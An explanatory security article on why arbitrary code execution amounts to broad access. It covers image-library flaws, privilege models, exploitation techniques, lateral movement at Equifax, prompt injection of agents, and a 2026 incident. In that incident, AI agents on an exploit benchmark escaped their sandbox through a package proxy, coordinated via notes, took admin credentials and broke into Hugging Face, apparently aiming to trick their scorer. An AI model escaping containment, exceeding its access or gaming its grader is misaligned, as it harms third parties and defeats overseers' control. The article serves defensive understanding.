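# Arbitrary code execution: why it is treated as equivalent to broad access

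## What is arbitrary code execution?

Arbitrary code execution is the ability to run instructions of one's choice inside a program or on a computer. In computer security, the term usually describes what an attacker gains from a flaw in someone else's software. When the attacker gains this ability over a network, security engineers call it remote code execution (RCE). They rank it among the most serious results a flaw can have, and they commonly assume that an attacker who can run code in one program will soon control much more than that program.

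For example, a web service might let anyone upload a photograph to be resized. A program on the server opens the file, makes a smaller copy and sends the copy back. Few operators write that program themselves. Many use ImageMagick, an open-source toolkit for converting images, which relies on smaller libraries for particular formats. A stranger who uploads a picture controls only the contents of the file, and how much harm those contents can do depends on which flaw in the software they trigger.

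### Three flaws in a photo service

The mildest outcome is a crash. Many phones save photographs in the HEIF format, which many applications decode with an open-source library called libheif. CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, described a flaw in libheif that lets a crafted picture crash any application using the library. It had no evidence "at this time" that an attacker could use the flaw to read memory or run code. ImageMagick has had a similar weakness with PNG files. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-44267* (2023), a catalogue entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a picture that leaves the conversion program waiting for input. The stranger can keep the photo service offline by uploading such a file repeatedly, but can't use it to read or change any data.

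A file leak is worse than a stalled conversion. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-44268* (2023), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the same version of ImageMagick could embed the contents of a file from the server in the picture it had just resized, if ImageMagick had permission to read that file. The stranger uploads a picture, downloads the thumbnail and finds, say, the server's configuration inside it. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-44268* (2023) scores this flaw at 6.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's usual scale of severity. The stalled conversion received the same score, because the scale doesn't account for whether the leaked file contains something sensitive, such as passwords.

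In May 2016, a flaw nicknamed ImageTragick came to light in the image-processing software ImageMagick, which uses outside programs to process certain formats. To run one of these programs, ImageMagick builds a command from details such as the filename and passes it to the shell, the part of the operating system that carries out typed commands. ImageMagick filtered those details too loosely, so a crafted image could contain characters with a special meaning to the shell, which would then run the attacker's command along with the intended one. CERT Coordination Center's *ImageMagick does not properly validate input before processing images using a delegate* (2016) named a web server that accepts image uploads as a common vulnerable set-up, and passed on a report that attackers were already using the flaw.

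The flaw scored 9.3 for severity on the version of CVSS then in use. OSV's *CVE-2016-3714* (2016), from an open database of flaws in open-source software, gives 8.4 on the later version 3.1, with the highest rating for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The older score classes the attack as a network attack, and the newer one classes it as local. Both make sense, because on a laptop somebody has to open the malicious image, while behind an upload form the same software takes images from the whole internet. Whether code execution counts as "remote" can depend as much on where an operator has put the program as on the flaw.

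"Arbitrary" means that the stranger, once in, can choose what to do. A crash flaw has only one outcome, and the file leak only lets the stranger choose which file to read. Someone who can run code could do both of these things, and could also list the folders on the server, copy every customer's photographs, swap one picture for another, or install a program that starts again tomorrow. They can look at the result of each action before deciding on the next.

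A single flaw can also move from the mild category to the severe one as people study it. In June 2026 the software company JFrog published *PixelSmash*, an account of a flaw in FFmpeg, which does for video roughly what ImageMagick does for pictures. Some video formats store colour at half the vertical resolution of brightness, so for a frame 32 rows high FFmpeg reserves 16 rows of memory for colour. The decoder works through the frame in horizontal slices and takes the height of each slice from the file. If an attacker's file sets the slice heights to 31 rows and 1 row, the decoder rounds the colour rows up from 15.5 to 16 and from 0.5 to 1, and writes 17 rows into space for 16.

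Careless bytes in the surplus row crash the program, but an attacker can choose bytes that overwrite a pointer, a stored memory address, so that FFmpeg later calls the operating system's routine for running commands with a command the attacker has supplied. JFrog describes the result as reliable remote code execution from a 50 KB video. SC Media's *FFmpeg vulnerability 'PixelSmash' could enable RCE via video file* reports that the demonstration on Jellyfin, a media server, worked only with address space layout randomisation switched off. This defence puts the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses, and Linux turns it on by default, so "reliable" applies to a machine without one of its standard protections. The researchers think that a second flaw, one that reveals the addresses, could defeat the defence, but they have not shown this. Even so, the case is a reason not to assume that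 a flaw known only to cause crashes will never allow code execution.

### Where the code runs

The access an attacker gains by running code on a server depends on which process runs it. A process is a running program, with its own memory and a set of permissions from the operating system. When the photo service starts ImageMagick to shrink a picture, ImageMagick runs as a process. To read a file, open a network connection or start another program, a process must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the hardware and allows or denies each request.

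The kernel decides what a process may do largely by checking which user account it runs under. A careful operator gives the photo service its own account, with access to the upload folder and little else. The administrator account, called root on Linux and related systems, passes nearly all of the kernel's checks. According to the CERT Coordination Center, an attacker's code run through ImageTragick has the permissions of the user calling ImageMagick. Zero Day Initiative's *Academy Software Foundation OpenEXR EXR File Parsing Heap-based Buffer Overflow* (2025), an advisory on another image format, describes code running "in the context of the current process". In both cases the attacker inherits ambient authority, the permissions that any code in a process can use merely by running there. An attacker who wants more than the account allows needs privilege escalation, which means gaining more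 permissions on the same machine or in the same system.

Some permissions don't depend on the local kernel. The photo service probably stores its pictures on another machine, which it accesses with a credential (a password, key or token that the other machine accepts as proof of permission). If an attacker copies the credential, it may also work from their own computer.

Operators also run processes in sandboxes, which are environments meant to limit what the code inside them can read, change or contact. One common type is the container, which gives a group of processes their own view of files, network and neighbouring processes but shares the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the physical host by software called a hypervisor. The main practical difference is that a flaw in the host's kernel can let code out of a container,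 whereas code in a virtual machine first has to get through a separate kernel and then the hypervisor.

These layers nest. The photo service's process may run in a container, the container in a virtual machine, and the virtual machine on a physical server shared with other customers. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, used this kind of nesting to test whether AI models could break out of containers. They placed a secret file in a virtual machine, started a container inside it, and gave the model a shell in the container, with root permissions for most tasks. Root in the container was not supposed to be enough to read the secret. The model first had to cross a security boundary, a separation between two levels of permission that a system is meant to enforce. A model that succeeded would still be inside the virtual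 machine, with another boundary between it and the researchers' own computer.

### The usual routes to code execution

Attackers reach code execution in many ways, most of which fall under five headings.

- Memory corruption, as in PixelSmash, happens when a program writes outside the memory it set aside and the attacker controls what it writes. The OpenEXR flaw had the same root: the software copied data from the file without properly checking its length.

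- Injection into an interpreter happens when a program passes outside data to something that executes text, such as a shell, and part of the data ends up as a command. ImageTragick worked this way. Ten years later the pattern persists: GitLab's *Pillow CVE-2026-112900* (2026) describes a flaw in Pillow, a widely used image library for the Python language, in which a filename could inject options into a call to another program.

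- Unsafe loading of data, or deserialization, concerns programs that save complex objects as a string of bytes and rebuild them later. Some formats let the bytes specify functions to call during the rebuilding, so, as Apiiro's *Code Execution Vulnerability* explains, an attacker can craft data that runs code while the program loads it.

- A malicious dependency is a software package that contains an attacker's code. The developer installs it, or installs something that relies on it, and the code runs with the permissions of the installer or of the finished program.

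- Permission given on purpose needs no flaw at all. Web browsers routinely download and run scripts from the sites their users visit. NIST's *mobile code*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, covers programs that arrive from remote systems and run locally "without explicit installation or execution by the recipient".

Opening a document sometimes means running a program. PostScript, an old format for printed pages, is itself a programming language, and Ghostscript, the usual software for displaying it, runs each document as a program inside a protective mode. iTnews' *AI-found Ghostscript flaw turned file uploads into remote code execution* (2026) reports how Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai hid PostScript in files with names ending in .jpg or .png. ImageMagick identifies a file by its contents rather than its name, so it passed the disguised files to Ghostscript. The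 code then switched off the protective mode and ran commands on the server. A photo service could therefore run strangers' PostScript programs without its owner knowing. The firm confirmed that this worked in ten products, though nobody had reported a real attack.

### AI agents and code execution by grant

AI agents have made deliberate permission to run code an ordinary product feature. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or a file editor. The model produces text, and the software around it runs any command it recognises in that text and returns the output to the model, which then produces its next step. In the container experiment, the model had one tool for submitting an answer and another for running shell commands. Marchand and colleagues observe that operators of such deployments grant code execution by design, so an attacker does not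 need to exploit a flaw to obtain it. By definition, an agent with a general shell tool has arbitrary code execution, within whatever limits are placed on the shell.

The operator intends this power to serve the operator's purposes, but an outsider can sometimes redirect it by prompt injection, which means placing text in an AI system's input that makes the system follow the outsider's instructions. The text may be in a web page, email or document that the agent reads. Prompt injection closely resembles ImageTragick because in both cases the software follows instructions in material it should treat only as data.

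Prompt injection leads to code execution if the injected text can steer what an agent types into a shell, because an outsider is then choosing the commands. Not every prompt injection does this. *CVE-2026-14898*, from the security company Rapid7, describes a flaw in the macOS desktop app for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Hidden instructions in something Codex processed could induce the model to write an image's web address containing secrets from the session. The app fetched the image automatically, which sent the secrets to the attacker's server. Rapid7 notes that nobody has demonstrated any direct ability to alter or disable anything this way, and it knows of no real attacks. In the photo service example, this flaw is closer to the file leak than to ImageTragick.

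### The case for counting it as broad access

A break-in in July 2026 closely resembles the photo service case. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how the security firm got into OpenAI's community forum, which Discourse hosted on its discussion platform. According to TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026), Discourse's image checker did not support HEIF and left the uploaded picture to ImageMagick, which called libheif, where a memory error let the firm run code.

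That gave Hacktron a foothold, the first place in a target's systems where an attacker can run code. By 6 a.m. UTC, it had both the foothold and administrative access to the forum. By 3:30 that afternoon, it had used OpenAI employees' accounts to propose a harmless change in the company's internal code repository. Security engineers call this lateral movement, which means using access to one system to enter another. Discourse later sandboxed its image processing.

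To do all of this, Hacktron needed both the image flaw and a mistake in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets one login work on several sites. Without the single sign-on mistake, Hacktron would have controlled only the forum. That would have been serious for the forum's members, but it would not have given Hacktron access to OpenAI's source code.

Defenders usually treat code execution as broad access. They assume that an attacker who achieves it has everything the compromised process is allowed to access, and will soon have more. Official ratings often reflect the same view. GitLab notes that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, rated the technical impact of the Pillow flaw as "total" although nobody had reported an attack.

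The first part of the rule nearly follows from the definitions, since the kernel checks which account a process runs under, not who wrote its instructions. The second part is a prediction about reach, meaning everything a process can affect, directly or through other systems it could take over. Reach depends on which credentials are left accessible, which other flaws exist and how well the process is isolated, all of which vary between machines.

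## Why does running code in a process give everything the process may do?

An attacker who runs code in a process can do anything the operating system permits that process to do. The kernel allows or refuses a request based on which process sent it, not which instructions in the process led to it. An attacker who chooses those instructions can therefore make the permitted requests in any order, as often as they like, with any file name or network address. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, defines exploitation in these terms, with the attacker diverting a program so that it "performs actions of his choice with its credentials".

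### The kernel checks the process, not its instructions

To open a file on Linux, a program sends the kernel the file's name and requests read or write access. It doesn't attach a password or other proof of permission, because the kernel decides whether to allow the request based on the account the process runs under.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare ambient authority to doors that need no keys and open automatically for anyone entitled to enter. An attacker who controls a process can therefore use it to access anything the process is allowed to access.

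The kernel could keep separate permissions for every running program, but the usual design makes this awkward. Each file has a list of who may use it, and somebody would have to keep that list up to date as processes start and end. Miller and colleagues explain that designers therefore group processes under user accounts, which rarely change. In the photo service, ImageMagick needs only to read one picture and write one thumbnail, but it runs under the service's account and so has all of the service's permissions.

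Memory works similarly. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describe a simple computer in which a hardware register holds the start and length of the memory a program may use. The hardware checks every access against those two numbers, and the running program has full access within that range. They compare information under a single protection to diamonds in one vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them.

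### What an attacker gets from the photo service

Suppose the photo service runs under its own account, with the permissions below. Its only credential is the password to a database on another machine. The database holds the finished pictures and the customers' names and email addresses.

| Permission | How the service uses it | How an attacker's code could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write the upload folder | Opens each new picture | Copy, replace or delete every picture in the folder |
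| Read and write the thumbnail folder | Saves a small copy | Put any file where customers will download it |
| Read the configuration file | Finds the database password | Copy the password |
| Connect to the database server | Looks up one customer and stores one picture | Read, change or delete every record the password covers |
| Connect to any web address | Fetches pictures that customers submit as links | Send data out and fetch further instructions |

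An attacker can steal the customer database by combining rows of this table, though no single row is enough. The attacker's code reads the password from the configuration file, requests every customer's record from the database, and sends the records to a web address the attacker controls. The kernel allows the file read and both connections because the process is permitted to make them, and the database accepts the password because it is correct.

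Removing one permission may not stop the attack. If the operator blocks connections to the web, the code can write the customer records into a thumbnail, and the attacker can download the thumbnail as any other customer would. Data left the server the same way in the ImageMagick file leak described earlier.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

An outsider can sometimes misuse a program's permissions without running any code in it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. A compiler there recorded usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the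 compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the company lost the billing information.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both its user and its own special permission, and no way to indicate which to use for a particular file. He finds problems with having the compiler check file names. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have legitimate access to SYSX. A check for the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission.

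Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. The user in Hardy's story controlled only a file name, so could misuse one permission in one way. Someone running code in the compiler could have chosen which files it wrote to and what it wrote.

The standard advice for limiting this kind of damage is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder write that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit when a privilege is misused.

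The operator of the photo service could follow this advice by moving the resizing into a separate process with its own account. That process would read from an incoming folder and write to an outgoing one, with no network access and no permission to read the configuration file. An attacker who got in through ImageMagick would then be unable to read the password or connect to the database. They could still read other customers' pictures waiting in the incoming folder, because the account can read the whole folder. Even with least privilege, code execution gives the attacker everything the process may do, but that includes fewer permissions.

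### Why the operator can't simply inspect the code first

An operator might prefer to leave the permissions alone and examine code before it runs, rejecting anything harmful. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how well this can work. It concerns Turing machines, a mathematical model of computer programs. Grinnell College's *Rice's Theorem* (2022) states it for any property P that meets two conditions:

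- P is non-trivial, meaning that some machines have it and others don't.
- P depends only on the machine's language, which is the set of inputs it accepts. If L(M₁) = L(M₂), then M₁ and M₂ either both have the property or both lack it.

By the theorem, every such property is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. The same reasoning applies to a program's output.

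No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would ever output the photo service's customer list. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, and a perfect checker would make this possible. For any program Q, one could write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and then, if Q finishes, outputs the list. The new program would output the list exactly when Q finishes, so checking it would reveal whether Q finishes. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a version of Rice's theorem for static analysis, the examination of programs without running them.

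The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited and a checker could in principle go through every state the machine can be in. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits, so the exception is of little practical help.

Useful checks are still possible despite the theorem. Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) lists restricted systems and conservative approximations as two ways of coping with it in practice. The photo service could accept only instructions such as "resize to 200 by 200" or "rotate by 90 degrees". This small language has no loops and no way to request a file, so the operator can work out everything a set of instructions might do.

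A conservative checker accepts a program only if it can establish that the program is safe. For example, it might reject any program containing an instruction that could open a network connection. This would exclude some harmless programs, including those that never run the instruction. But if the rule is sound enough, the operator doesn't have to predict what each program will do.

Inspection has a more practical weakness in cases such as ImageTragick and PixelSmash. The operator believed the service was receiving pictures or videos, so there was no program to inspect. Even inspected code can fetch new instructions while running if it has network access. The operator would also need a definition of "harmful" that distinguishes theft from normal use, since the photo service's job is to send customers' pictures over the internet.

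### How small flaws grow into full control

The argument so far assumes an attacker who can already run any instructions. Many flaws at first give an attacker much less, such as the ability to overwrite a few bytes of memory. Defenders have tried to stop attackers from turning this limited power into full control, but researchers have repeatedly shown that this is harder than it seemed.

#### Return-oriented programming

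In a classic memory attack, the attacker writes new instructions into the program's memory and makes the processor run them. Operating systems responded by letting a program write to a given part of memory or execute it, but not both. Attackers could still redirect the program to functions it already contained, typically in the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads. Defenders considered this attack weaker because they thought that the attacker could only call one function after another, without branching, and that removing the most useful functions would limit the attack further.

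Shacham showed that both beliefs were wrong. His technique, return-oriented programming, uses fragments of existing code that are two or three instructions long and end in a return instruction. This instruction makes the processor continue at an address stored in an area of memory called the stack. An attacker who controls the stack can therefore make the processor run the fragments in whatever order they choose.

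On the x86 processors that Shacham studied, these fragments are plentiful. Instructions vary in length and can start at any byte, so a processor that starts one byte late may read different but valid instructions, much as a reader can find "dress" inside "address". Shacham's search tool found thousands of usable sequences in one version of the C library. He used a small selection of them to build operations for arithmetic, memory access, branching and requests to the kernel. With these operations, an attacker who has added no code can perform any computation and, through the kernel requests, use the process's permissions.

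Shacham conjectured more broadly, based on his work on that library, that any sufficiently large body of x86 code would contain enough fragments. A later journal article, *Return-Oriented Programming*, also covers the SPARC processor, which has a very different design, so the technique doesn't depend on the peculiarities of x86. With this technique, an attacker can run instructions of their choice entirely by rearranging instructions that the developer supplied.

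#### Data-oriented programming

Another defence, control-flow integrity, checks that a program moves between its instructions only along paths that its code allows. This can block return-oriented programming, which jumps to places the developer never intended. But a program's behaviour also depends on its data. In one known attack on the file server wu-ftpd, the attacker overwrites a stored user number with 0, the number for root. The server then follows its normal path and gains root's permissions.

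*Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) showed how to build far more elaborate attacks of this kind. A server might have a loop that adds two numbers or copies a value each time it handles a message. If a memory flaw lets the attacker choose which numbers the loop adds and where it puts the result, each message can carry out one step of the attacker's computation while the program follows only its permitted paths.

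In nine real programs, the study found 7,518 pieces of code that could serve as steps and 5,052 loops that might chain them together. It confirmed that attackers could reach 1,273 of the steps through known flaws. Eight of the programs had steps suitable for simulating arbitrary computation, and the study confirmed that an attacker could build such a computation in two of them.

They also built three complete attacks, partly by hand. One of them interacted with the target more than 700 times. All three worked with address randomisation on, unlike the PixelSmash demonstration. So control-flow checks can't be relied on to limit what an attacker can do with a memory flaw, although finding the right pieces of code and making them work together still takes considerable effort.

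An attacker who can make a program compute anything still may not be able to use all of its permissions. A data-oriented attack follows the program's existing code paths, so it can make only the kernel requests that those paths contain. If a program has permission to delete files but no code that deletes them, the attacker may need another technique to do so.

#### Weird machines

Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, explains in general terms why small flaws can have large effects. A developer has an intended machine in mind, with a set of valid states and rules for moving between them, and writes a program to imitate that machine on a real computer. A flaw can put the program into a "weird state", which has no counterpart in the intended machine.

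The program usually keeps running, but it applies its normal rules to data that no longer means what the developer intended. Each new input from the attacker changes that data again, so the inputs act as instructions for an accidental computer, which Dullien calls a weird machine. An exploit is a program for this machine that breaks one of the intended program's security guarantees. Nobody designed or documented the weird machine, which helps explain why even experts misjudge whether a flaw is exploitable.

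Dullien illustrates the idea with a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a password. When someone sends a correct password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes both. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so about 4.3 billion are possible. He imagines an attacker who can pause the server at any moment and flip one bit of its memory, anywhere except in a few protected cells. He then compares two versions of the server's code.

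One version keeps its records in linked lists, where each record holds the location of the next. The attacker flips a bit so that one of these links points one cell too far, and the server reads parts of two neighbouring records as one. When the attacker retrieves this false record, the server's normal clean-up overwrites another person's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then sends that number and receives the other person's secret.

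The other version stores the pairs one after another in a plain array. Dullien proves that the same attacker gains almost nothing here by flipping a bit. An attacker who can't flip bits could achieve the same result with at most 10,000 extra messages. Even if every extra message were a new password guess, the chance of success would rise by only about two in a million.

The two versions do the same job, so they differ in exploitability because of how they arrange their data. This is the best evidence against assuming that every memory flaw can lead to code execution. However, the proof covers only a very small program and a single flipped bit, and Dullien thinks that programs which resist exploitation are the exception when attackers have enough time to prepare.

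### Where the argument stops

An attacker who runs code in a process gains only that process's permissions. In the photo service, they can't read another account's private files, change the kernel or open a billing database that requires a different password. To do any of these, they need something more, such as a second flaw or a credential with wider access.

The argument also depends on how the operating system assigns permissions. A different design, based on object capabilities, removes ambient authority. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. A program without a capability for a file can't request the file, even if it knows the name.

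In Hardy's example, the compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the user would hand it another for the debugging output. The compiler would have to use one or the other for each write, so the confusion couldn't arise. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't give the compiler one. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves formally that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different, not two ways of recording the same permissions.

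Engineers have built such systems. Hardy's company developed one called KeyKOS. *Objects as secure capabilities* (Duffy, 2015) describes another, in which a program lists the capabilities it needs and, when the program starts, the system decides which to grant. In a photo service built this way, the resizing process could receive a capability to read one picture and another to write one thumbnail. An attacker running code in that process would still get everything the process may do, but they could only read a picture they had uploaded themselves and write its thumbnail.

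The main drawback of capability systems is that developers have to build software differently. Most existing programs open files by name, but in a capability system another component has to select what each program needs and pass it along. Hardy warns against adding capabilities on top of the traditional mechanisms, because some systems built this way had more of the disadvantages of both than the benefits. He argues that capabilities have to be the foundation of the system, which makes gradual adoption difficult.

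Taking access away also requires some planning. If Alice gives Bob a capability for a file, she can't simply take it back. Miller and colleagues describe the usual solution, where Alice instead gives Bob a capability for an intermediary object that forwards his requests to the file. She can then end his access by disabling the intermediary. Forwarding adds a step to each request, although systems can reduce the delay by storing the intermediary's destination.

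The evidence on speed is mixed. Miller and colleagues mention a comparison in which KeyKOS occasionally needed two calls where another capability system needed one. Hardy reports excellent performance and says his capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent conventional ones, but he was a senior architect at the company behind KeyKOS.

Ordinary Unix systems offer a partial version. When a program opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file and can be passed to another process. The UT Austin lecture *The Confused Deputy* uses this to fix Hardy's compiler. A separate launcher opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, which never handles the file's name. This protects an uncompromised compiler from a misleading file name. But an attacker who runs code inside the compiler can still open other files by name with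 any permissions the compiler's account has, unless the operator has removed those permissions.

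## How does access to one process spread to other systems?

Access spreads because a process usually has something that another system will accept, such as a password, a token or a place on a private network. An attacker who controls the process can use these to enter the second system, then search there for a way into a third. In the photo service, code running under the service's account can't open the billing database by default, because the database requires a different password. But if an administrator saved that password in a script that the account can read, an attacker who finds the script can open the database too.

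### The usual sequence

Intruders tend to survey the machine, collect credentials, escalate their privileges, move to other machines and then set up persistent access. They may skip or reorder steps, and they often repeat the process on each new machine.

An attacker who has just gained access knows little about where the code is running, so the first commands usually check which account the process runs under, which other programs are running and which machines the process can contact. Operating systems give this information to almost any process because ordinary software needs it too, for example to find its database. The US Government Accountability Office's *Data Protection* (2018) describes attackers using scanning programs to map a network and find data worth stealing. Scanning can expose the attacker, because a photo service that suddenly contacts hundreds of machines looks odd to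 anyone monitoring the network.

An attacker's code can often read a program's credentials because the program has to log in to other systems without a person's help. For example, the operator of the photo service stores the database password where the program can read it each time it restarts, such as in a configuration file or an environment variable (a named setting that a program receives when it starts). Encrypting the password helps less than it seems to, since the program also needs the means to decrypt it. Cloud providers offer an alternative called a metadata service, which gives temporary credentials to programs on a rented machine. Unless the operator restricts access to this service, an attacker's code on that machine can request them too.

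Privilege escalation usually relies on a flaw in the kernel, a flaw in a program that runs as root, or a mistake such as letting any account edit a script that root runs. Attackers could steal the photo service's customer records without it. Escalation matters more on a machine that runs containers for many services, because root on the host can read every container's files and memory.

In GAO's description of lateral movement, attackers use the first system's access rights to get into other servers, with standard tools that blend in with normal network activity. This works because a request with the right password looks the same whether the photo service or an intruder sends it. Many organisations also check connections from the internet more strictly than connections between their own machines, so an attacker inside the network can reach systems that outsiders can't.

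Attackers try to make their access last because the operator may soon fix the original flaw. They can add a user account, schedule a program to run every night, or keep a stolen credential. A stolen password works until somebody changes it, even after the operator has patched ImageMagick.

### Equifax, 2017

In 2017, attackers breached Equifax, one of the three major US credit-reporting companies, through a website for handling disputes. From May to July, they accessed personal data on at least 145.5 million people in the United States and nearly 1 million elsewhere, according to GAO. The House Oversight Committee (2018) reported that Equifax suspected the attackers had got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications.

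A dispute portal needs to look up records, but it rarely needs access to the records of half a country's population. Equifax's investigation attributed the breach to problems with identification, detection, data governance and the segmentation of its databases. Segmentation affects lateral movement most directly because it divides systems so that access to one part doesn't give access to the rest. With strict segmentation, an attacker who controlled the portal could still have read the dispute documents, but would have needed another credential or flaw to open an unrelated database. GAO drew on documents from Equifax and its security consultant and did not independently verify the company's controls, so it is hard to know how much each problem contributed.

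On 30 July, Equifax noticed suspicious traffic from a second internet address and shut the portal down, which the House Oversight Committee says ended the attack. The attackers had apparently extracted data for weeks while depending on the website they first broke into, so a very large theft doesn't require persistence on other machines.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline. Hugging Face published its own timeline on 27 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. All times below are in UTC.

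#### How the agents reached the internet

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They worked in containers with no direct internet access. Because some tasks require extra software, OpenAI let them send requests to a package proxy, a server that downloads software from the internet for the machines behind it and keeps copies. The proxy was Artifactory, made by JFrog, the company that published PixelSmash.

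Agents in earlier training and test runs had found ways to misuse this arrangement. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it, and agents gradually began using such notes as a message board. On 26 May, agents first made Artifactory relay their requests to outside addresses. A month later, others found a flaw that let them exchange an ordinary Artifactory credential, which many research workloads shared, for an administrator's. By 29 June, they were running their own code in Artifactory.

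OpenAI had a warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and took it offline. Investigators then found an unauthorised user account and other signs that the agents had gained administrator access. They revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt Artifactory and removed the shared credential from new workloads. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

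At 00:06 on 8 July, the agents exploited a different flaw in the rebuilt Artifactory and reached a public bug-tracking site. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) put the start of the earliest run in their records at about 21:00 the previous evening, some three hours earlier. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

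On 9 July, two agents separately gained root on the virtual machines that held their containers. One of them then tried to connect to the internet. Root had given it full control of its virtual machine but not internet access, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent reached the internet by exploiting Artifactory instead.

Artifactory was a confused deputy here, like the compiler in Hardy's story. The agents did not need to run code in Artifactory to escape this way. OpenAI's report dates a second takeover of Artifactory to 08:46 on 13 July, when the agents had already spread through Hugging Face's systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a conference talk by OpenAI, describes that takeover before turning to Hugging Face, so a reader could easily mistake it for the escape route.

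The agents next gained a base outside OpenAI. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put an application online that didn't require a login. The agents ran code in it at 08:30 on 9 July and had an interactive root shell in its container by evening. According to Hugging Face's timeline, they controlled the rest of the campaign from there.

#### Entry to Hugging Face

The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about ExploitGym. OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe an attempt to steal the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues, who examined about 1,300 agent transcripts, concluded that the agents were mainly interested in how the automatic scorer worked. Many already believed their tasks were impossible and wanted to trick the scorer into passing them. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts and warn that these tools made mistakes.

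At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent reported that it had found the first credentials, 14 Hugging Face user tokens, in a public dataset. All of them had permission to upload files. Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets, for example to show visitors a preview of the first few rows. A stranger who can upload a dataset can therefore choose what Hugging Face's machines will open, just as a stranger can choose which picture the photo service resizes.

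At 04:38 on 11 July, one of these machines, called a worker, opened a crafted dataset and returned the contents of its own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the full reconstruction, described this as the first of two routes to code execution. The later timeline and OpenAI's report both describe it as a file leak.

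The dataset was in HDF5, a scientific data format that by design lets one file refer to data in another. *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, by the HDF Group, the organisation behind the format, explains that the software read the local files "using the hosting service's permissions". Hugging Face had a filter to stop datasets from fetching outside addresses, but it did not cover files already on the worker, according to the news site Forkast.

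At 16:07, nearly eleven and a half hours after the leak, an agent ran its first command on a worker. It used a second flaw, in how Hugging Face processed a dataset's settings. The agents already had production credentials, but now they could also explore the worker's environment and use whatever permissions they found.

#### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face ran its workers on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. The machines, called nodes, form a cluster, and containers run on them in small groups called pods. Programs in a pod can have a service account, an identity with a token for sending requests to the cluster. Depending on the permissions administrators give the account, these programs can read stored passwords or start new pods.

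The table follows the agents' progress, using the times in OpenAI's report.

| Time | Access gained | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 16:07 | Commands on one worker | A flaw in the processing of dataset settings |
| 11 July, by 17:58 | Commands on several workers, and cloud credentials from them | The same flaw, and credentials available to the workers |
| 11 July, 20:18 | A key to the company's private network | The cluster's stored secrets contained it |
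| Night of 11 July | Root on a production node | A worker's access to the cluster's management interfaces |
| Around midnight | An administrator's view of a cluster, and a list of about 54 Kubernetes destinations | A worker's token could read the secret of an access-management tool |
| Early on 12 July | New pods in two connected clusters, one with access to its host's files | Permission to create pods there |
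| 12 July, 22:59 | A connection to the company's private network | The key from the previous evening |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Copies of private source code | The network connection and a repository credential |

OpenAI says the agents went from one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. After the first two rows, the agents seem to have needed no new flaw in Hugging Face's software. They used tokens, keys and permissions that the workers held or could request. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly concludes that the agents relied mainly on service credentials once they could run code.

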